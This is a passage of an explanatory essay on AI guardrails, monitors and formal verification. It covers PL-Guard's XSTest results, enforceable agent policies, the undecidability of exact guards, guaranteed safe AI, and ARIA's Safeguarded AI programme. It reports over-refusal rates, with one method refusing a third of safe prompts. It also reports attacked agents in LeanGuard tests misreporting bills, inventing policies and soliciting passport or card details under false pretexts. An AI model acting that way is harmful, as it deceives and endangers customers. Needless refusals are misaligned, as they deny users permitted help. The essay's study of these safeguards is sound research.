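Suppose a rule counts an answer as unsafe if the request is harmful and the answer contains harmful instructions. If the model assigns these predicates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their product, 0.72, is above the threshold of 0.5, and the system rewrites the answer. If the model misclassifies a poisoner's question as a novelist's research and lowers the first probability to 0.3, the product is 0.24, and the system sends the answer unless another rule flags it.

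The researchers tested the system on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a harmless question that mentions violence. Another language model graded the answers. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts | Unneeded refusals on 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
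| Language model as judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard gave 11 fewer harmful answers and refused 23 more harmless requests. Chatterji and colleagues defend this tradeoff because a harmful answer is usually worse than a needless refusal. That is reasonable for questions about poison, but a pharmacist's customers might weigh the two errors differently. The safe prompts in XSTest are deliberately tricky, so the refusal rate should be lower in ordinary use. One harmful answer in 200 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.4% on similar prompts.

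Engineers can inspect the system's predicates, which is its main advantage over a single judge. If the system refuses a history question, they can see whether the model misjudged the request or the rule was too broad. Making the rules more detailed by going from 4 predicates to 16 cut the rate of harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, but going to 24 brought no further improvement.

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates whole statements into logic. The Amazon paper *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model, with optional help from a person, first turns a written policy into formulas. When a chatbot later gives an answer, models translate it into logic too, and a solver checks whether it follows from the policy. If correctness is critical, the system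 makes several translations and compares their meanings.

The researchers report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never certifies an invalid statement. This figure comes from tests on Amazon's own benchmarks, so it is an empirical result, like the labeler's error rates, and not a guarantee proved by the solver. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that checked 10,000 invalid statements would certify about 100 of them. Comparing several translations catches random errors, but it won't catch an error that appears in every translation because the original sentence is ambiguous. It also reduces the number of statements certified, because the system withholds approval when the translations disagree.

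### How much of a policy needs no judgment

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the requirements in three benchmarks' policies ordinary code can enforce. The benchmarks cover customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. The count excludes policy sentences that are not rules for the agent.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable without a model's judgment |
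|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Most of the 93 rules need only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. Only five need temporal logic or tracking of where information flows. But when the rules were only in the agent's instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code removed a large class of these violations without reducing the share of completed tasks.

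The other 33 requirements fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Others forbid the agent from making up information. A third group sets the order of a conversation, such as asking for the traveller's details before the trip details. The rest depend on common sense, such as not offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it".

The 74% figure is optimistic for policies in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave the agent no policy, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". The researchers could count requirements only where someone had already written precise ones. Language models, rather than practitioners, generated the medical policy, partly through an automated hazard analysis. However, the researchers regard 74% as a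 lower bound, since better tools might enforce more requirements.

Engineers can often replace a requirement that takes judgment to check with one that code can check exactly, but this changes what is required. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a stranded passenger who writes "I want my money back for the hotel". The mismatch with the intended meaning is now in the specification, as it is when a force threshold defines "collision".

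### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

Better models will probably make fewer labeling errors, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no software can avoid errors entirely for some policies. The paper defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as an algorithm that blocks or passes each output. A *sound* guard blocks every forbidden output, a *permissive* guard passes every permitted one, and an *exact* guard does both. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether an output is forbidden.

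The theorem assumes that the language model could produce any finite string of characters. Under that assumption, decidable policies are the only ones that an exact guard can enforce. For any other policy, each possible guard gets an infinite number of outputs wrong, and a guard that is sound also blocks an infinite number of outputs that the policy permits.

The policy "Never output a program that would delete the customer database" is undecidable. For any program P, there is a second program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the database. The second program deletes the database exactly when P eventually finishes. A guard that classified all such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given P finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

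Every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it exact, which is impossible. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem leaves a good deal possible:

- *Limited length.* If a model's outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, and an exact guard exists in principle. But no general method can construct such guards for every length limit, and the theorem doesn't say what any particular one would cost.
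- *Rare errors.* For any given pattern of use, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It could pass a long list of common harmless outputs and block the rest. An attacker, however, does not follow the usual pattern of use.
- *Restricted outputs.* An exact guard can enforce a list of banned phrases, or judge programs that always stop within a number of steps that one can calculate from their text.
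- *Watching actions.* A runtime monitor that observes every action and can stop it enforces "never delete the database" exactly, by stopping the program when it is about to do so. It doesn't have to predict anything.

The last point supports the design of Agent-C and LeanGuard, which check the refund call rather than the conversation that led to it. Checking the call doesn't help when sending a text is itself the harm, because the monitor must then classify the text before it goes out.

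The theorem explains little about the errors in PL-Guard or the misread approval. Real chatbots have length limits, and "abusive" and "harm" have no agreed boundaries, so there is no fixed set to decide. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that would lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealized reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. They also describe their results as consequences of older theorems, and their paper is a first preprint. The theorem is useful in practice because it rules out a promise that a vendor might otherwise make.

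### Writing specifications with exact predicates only

A company could avoid the labeler by keeping judged predicates out of its specifications. Its guarantee would then depend on the database, the checker's code and the wording of the rules, all of which engineers can inspect. Risk would no longer grow with the number of conversations as it does when label errors add up, and users could not persuade the checker to approve a refund. For agents that move money or change records, this is a large gain with few drawbacks, and the compliance results for Agent-C and LeanGuard support it.

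A specification limited to tool calls cannot express some harms. In LeanGuard's test, 289 attacks succeeded even though the guard let through no call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it let through no call at all. The agents misreported the amount of a bill, invented company policies, asked customers for passport or card details under a false pretext, and altered diagnoses. Those runs satisfied every formula about tool calls. Among attacks that the testers judged by the reply alone, the guard reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

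Companies can handle some of these cases by showing fixed text instead of text the model writes. Hong and colleagues propose this for cancellation summaries, which makes the text exact too. Fixed text works for receipts, but a patient who describes an allergy needs an answer nobody has written in advance.

Judged predicates are safer when they can only block actions. In the refund rule, "approved" can unlock a payment, so one misreading can lose the shop €480. The shop could instead use the button and add a judged predicate that can only block, such as "the customer seems to be under pressure from someone else". If the labeler missed such a case, the shop would be no worse off than with the exact rules alone, and a false alarm would only send the refund to a human. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking can also do harm, since a guard may withhold a warning that somebody needed. When the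 harm exists only in the words of a reply, no exact rule can catch what the judge misses.

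## "Harm" as a predicate in verified world models

The refund rule protects a shop against one kind of loss. Some researchers want a much broader guarantee, that a powerful AI system will not harm people whatever task it is doing. Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of proposals *guaranteed safe AI*. In these proposals, a verifier must approve the AI system's output before the system can act on the world. The verifier needs a world model, which predicts the output's consequences, and a safety specification, which defines which consequences are acceptable.

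In the paper's formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that a run never violates a temporal logic formula. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally decide through deliberation how much risk to accept.

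### Ranking world models and specifications

The paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented":

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets |
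| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas that use uninterpreted neural networks for some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Formulas that AI writes and people audit part by part |
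| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

Guaranteed safe AI therefore allows learned predicates. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a specification can use neural networks as predicates, so concepts that are hard to define by hand can be learned instead. They rank such a specification above hand-written formulas that cover only limited properties.

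This ranking makes sense only because it assumes success at each level, and a neural predicate succeeds only if it means what its name suggests. Level 4 covers more kinds of harm than level 3, but its guarantee has this extra condition. In the refund example, if the manager approves by pressing a button, the rule has only exact predicates and belongs at level 3. If a language model judges whether the manager approved, the rule is closer to level 4, even though it is less reliable than the button version.

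### Discounting a proof for a faulty model

Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how much to trust a proof when the world model may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model. The policy should then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the formula for a labeler with independent misses. If the delivery robot's missed hazards count as errors in the model, even a perfect proof supports a probability of only about 90.5% for one day.

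The formula requires the bound ε to hold at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. If ε is only an average and the errors can follow any pattern, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is then 0% instead of 37%. The footnote, a simple illustration, doesn't explain how to find ε. For labels, engineers would have to estimate it from tests.

### Three places where perception enters

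Many predicates in a world model need no classifier. The model can represent the robot and a pedestrian as shapes with positions and define "collision" as contact between the shapes, which the verifier can evaluate exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that designers can formalize the safety of a whole self-driving car even if nobody can formalize what it means for its object detector to be correct. But the guarantee still depends on perception in three places.

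A proof needs a starting state. It might show that the robot is safe for the next ten seconds if nobody is within three metres now, but the robot has to use its camera to check whether anyone is. A perfect model of physics wouldn't help it detect the child behind the van. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that toxicity raises a similar problem, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the condition of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. They propose estimating such facts from data, with conservative allowances for uncertainty.

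The specification may also contain predicates, such as "harm", that have no formula in terms of positions and speeds. A neural network would have to classify the world model's predicted outcomes as harmful or not, and these outcomes may look quite different from its training examples.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues want to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to switch to a trustworthy backup system if there are any. The runtime monitors described earlier check whether the rule holds, whereas this one checks the model. It needs a prediction of what the sensors should record, and the formal definition requires the world model to predict observations as well as states. For a camera, this requires the sensor model that Scarbro and colleagues consider infeasible. Designers could compare labels instead of images, but if the world model predicted an empty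 pavement and the labeler reported "clear" when a child was there, the labels would match and the monitor would miss the error.

### A causal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from the definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). The definition uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One can find out what would have happened if the robot had stopped by setting the variable for its action to "stop" and recomputing everything that depends on it.

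The definition adds a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome o, and a *default utility* d, which represents what is normal in the situation. In the simplified version that Dalrymple and colleagues give, an action x with outcome o causes harm if

- u(o) < d, and
- some alternative action x′ would have led to an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o).

Suppose the robot rolls over a woman's foot, which gives her a utility of 0.6. The default is 0.9, and she would have had 0.9 if the robot had stopped, so the robot harmed her. This simple test fails in some cases. If a cyclist would have run over the same foot a moment later, stopping would not have made her better off, so the robot's action does not count as harm under this test. The full definition handles such cases with a more complicated account of causation.

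The case is harder when the robot cannot help everyone. Anna and Bruno both order an inhaler, but the pharmacy has only one left. The robot takes it to Anna, and Bruno has an asthma attack. His utility is 0.5, but it would have been 0.9 if the robot had gone to him. With a default of 0.9, the robot has harmed Bruno. Going to Bruno would have harmed Anna, and staying in the depot would have harmed both. The rule "never cause harm" therefore forbids everything the robot can do.

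*Counterfactual harm* (2022) criticizes the definition by Beckers and colleagues because it can count harmless actions as harmful. In the paper's account, whether an action that causes a bad outcome is harmful depends on how it compares with a particular default action, whereas the definition by Beckers and colleagues in effect allows a comparison with any alternative. If the default is to stay in the depot, the robot did not harm Bruno, because he would have had no inhaler anyway. But with the same default, a robot that drives past a man who has collapsed in the rain does not harm him either, even if it could have called an ambulance.

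Lowering Bruno's default utility to 0.5 would also mean that the robot does not count as causing harm. Someone has to choose the default, and a better camera or proof would not determine what it should be.

### What a learned model would have to supply

To apply the causal definition on a real pavement, a system needs several inputs:

- the current facts, such as who is in the path and who has asthma;
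- the actual outcome, which may be a bruise that appears the next day;
- the outcome that each alternative action would have had;
- the utility of each outcome to the person affected;
- the default utility, which depends on what kind of situation it is.

Designers can specify some of these in advance for a narrow task, but in open-ended settings a learned model would have to supply most of them. If each of the five is right 99% of the time, the "harm" label could be wrong in up to 5% of cases.

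The alternative outcomes are harder to label than "person in path". Testers can photograph a pavement and record whether anyone was there, but nobody can record what would have happened to the same woman at the same moment if the robot had turned left. A randomized trial can compare averages across many people, and a simulator can rerun a simulated scene, but neither gives the true label for a real case. Engineers therefore can't directly measure a confusion matrix for this part of "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point" and acknowledge that applying it in a complex world model would be challenging.

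### Bounding harm with many theories

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed bounding the probability of harm without relying on a single world model. Their Bayesian predictor starts with a list of theories about the world, gives each theory T a prior probability P(T), and uses the data D to update it to a posterior probability P(T|D). When the theories disagree about whether an action is dangerous, a cautious system uses the one that predicts the highest probability of harm among those that are still plausible.

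The mathematics of such a bound is short. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory, T\*. By Bayes' rule,

1 / P(T\*|D) = Σ P(T) · P(D|T) / (w · P(D|T\*)),

where the sum runs over all theories. If the data really come from T\*, the average value of this quantity is at most 1/w. A quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the posterior probability of the true theory falls below δw with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

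P(harm | T\*, D, x) ≤ max P(harm | T, D, x),

where x is the proposed action and the maximum is over all theories with a posterior probability of at least δw. The system rejects x if the right-hand side is too high. A stronger version of the argument covers every step of a run at once. Unlike conformal prediction, the argument doesn't require exchangeable data, so the agent's own actions may influence what it observes.

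For example, let w be 0.1 and δ be 0.01. The system must then consider every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.001. The robot is deciding whether to drive through the dark archway:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| People hardly ever stand there | 0.95 | 0.01% |
| People shelter there from the rain | 0.0495 | 2% |
| Children play hide-and-seek there | 0.0005 | 50% |

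The average over the three theories is about 0.13%, but the cautious bound is 2%. The third theory is below the cutoff and doesn't count.

The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list, that designers know a lower limit for its prior probability, and that the posterior probabilities are exact. Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating the posterior probabilities exactly is usually intractable. They suggest training neural networks to approximate them, and expect the approximation to improve with more computation. Until the approximation converges, the bound has to allow for the network's error.

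The data must also record harm correctly. Suppose the labeler misses everyone in the archway, and the robot makes 1,000 trips through it without a reported collision. A theory that predicts harm on 2% of trips gives this record a probability of about 2 in a billion, so the theory soon falls below the cutoff. The bound then drops towards zero, even if the robot has been hitting people. The mathematics is still correct, but the list of theories never included the true one, in which the labeler is faulty.

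The result changes if the designers add the theory that people shelter in the archway and the labeler misses them. This theory predicts a clean record just as well as the theory that the archway is empty, so clean records never make it less probable relative to that one. If its prior probability is high enough, the bound stays at 2%, and the robot keeps out until someone checks the archway another way. This is an advantage over a single world model, because a suspected labeling error stays in the calculation. But the designers have to suspect the error first, and suspecting the labeler everywhere would keep the robot in the depot.

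### The dispute over feasibility

Like Fetzer, Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

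Dickson also argues that the initial data for strong guarantees will be missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, and he complains that Dalrymple and colleagues leave the problem of initial conditions to a footnote. The problem remains even if few safety proofs need a map of a brain. The delivery robot's proof lacks the one fact it needs, which is whether a child is standing behind the van.

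Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys. Another commenter accepted that one can prove what a program will do, but objected that proving it harmless to everything else is a different task. A program might send a series of innocent requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to account for every way the program could damage the rest of the world. The objection applies to "harm" because the term covers effects on anyone, anywhere.

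Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a related argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He prefers analyzing the threats directly. He also criticized a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, because biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

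Dalrymple and colleagues also give a narrower example, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the designers list the forbidden sequences, ordinary code can check for them, and the predicate is exact. But a new pathogen that isn't on the list would pass. Catching it would take a model that predicts whether a sequence causes disease, and that model would almost certainly have to be learned.

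Nora Ammann, a co-author who directs a British research programme in this area, answered both critics. She claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would address every risk from AI. Hatfield-Dodds, unconvinced, replied that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, which exclude natural language, and that bounds that are both sound and useful are not feasible outside those domains. He would welcome a demonstration that proved him wrong.

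### Do the replies help with labels?

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it can bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. This works well for dynamics, such as braking distances. The equivalent for labels is a perception contract, which helps when the label is a distance estimate but not when it is a "clear" that may be wrong at any step. A model that allows for such errors never lets the robot drive, as with the shield of Carr and colleagues. The reply therefore solves the labeling problem only where someone can bound the labeler's errors.

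She also argues that designers can list the states a system must not enter in a particular context instead of formalizing everything people value, which removes much of the difficulty of defining "harm". If the robot must stay off the road and below walking pace, a map, a positioning system and a speedometer supply the labels, and their errors are much easier to bound than a classifier's. The robot still needs a classifier to stay half a metre away from people. Listing forbidden states is probably her most useful reply to the labeling problem, but it works by avoiding learned predicates, so the guarantee no longer covers the harms those predicates would have described.

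Shorter time horizons make proofs easier, and Ammann thinks even short guarantees would be valuable. In one design she describes, the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still recover from the state the main controller is about to reach. But each proof needs a new starting state from the same perception system. If 100 short proofs cover the delivery robot's day instead of one long one, the chance that all of them hold is still about 90.5%. A short horizon helps if a person checks the scene before the next period begins.

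Runtime monitoring can catch some labeling errors. A monitor based on a model in which vehicles do not turn into bicycles could have reported a fault before the Tempe crash. Such a monitor would miss a consistent, plausible mistake, such as a labeler reporting a crouching man as empty pavement in every frame. Monitoring can be useful even when a guarantee is real, because the guarantee may depend on conditions that can fail, and a monitor can check some of them. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real overlooks this.

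Ammann's last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is true and useful, because once the assumption "the labeler is correct in every state the system reaches" is written down, testers know what to measure and regulators know what to question. But experts can't audit an uninterpreted network by reading it, as they can a causal model.

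Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that adequate world models should be possible, because an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only in a world that can be modeled accurately. Such a system would probably be a good labeler too, but designers who used it as one would depend on the kind of system they are trying to constrain. Its ability to recognize people is also no evidence that its "harm" label matches human judgment.

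### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest practical test of these ideas covered here is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann directs. It is funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

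In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training machine-learning models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and cancelled the separate machine-learning part. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

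Its first applications are in cybersecurity. The thesis cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Verifying software this way used to take a great deal of expert labour, and Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce it.

Cybersecurity also has predicates that need little or no perception. For example, a formula over a program's state can express exactly whether the program writes outside its allotted memory. Choosing cybersecurity therefore avoids most of the labeling problem, but the choice is weak evidence about how hard that problem is, because Ammann's stated reasons are the growing threat from AI-assisted hacking and the unusual potential for progress, not a failure to verify perception. Success in cybersecurity would also be weak evidence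 about whether anyone can verify a system that has to recognize people.

The thesis still includes specifications about harm, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which fixes the default action as the inhaler case requires. It also plans for systems that contain neural networks, and treats describing them as mainly a practical problem, since a network is a continuous function that the planned modelling language can already represent. This may be enough for a network that steers a machine, but a complete description of a network that reports "person in path" does not establish whether a person is there when the network reports one.

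Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help them audit both. It hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where guarantees would depend on sensors. As of May 2026, ARIA had not yet allocated all its money for applications.
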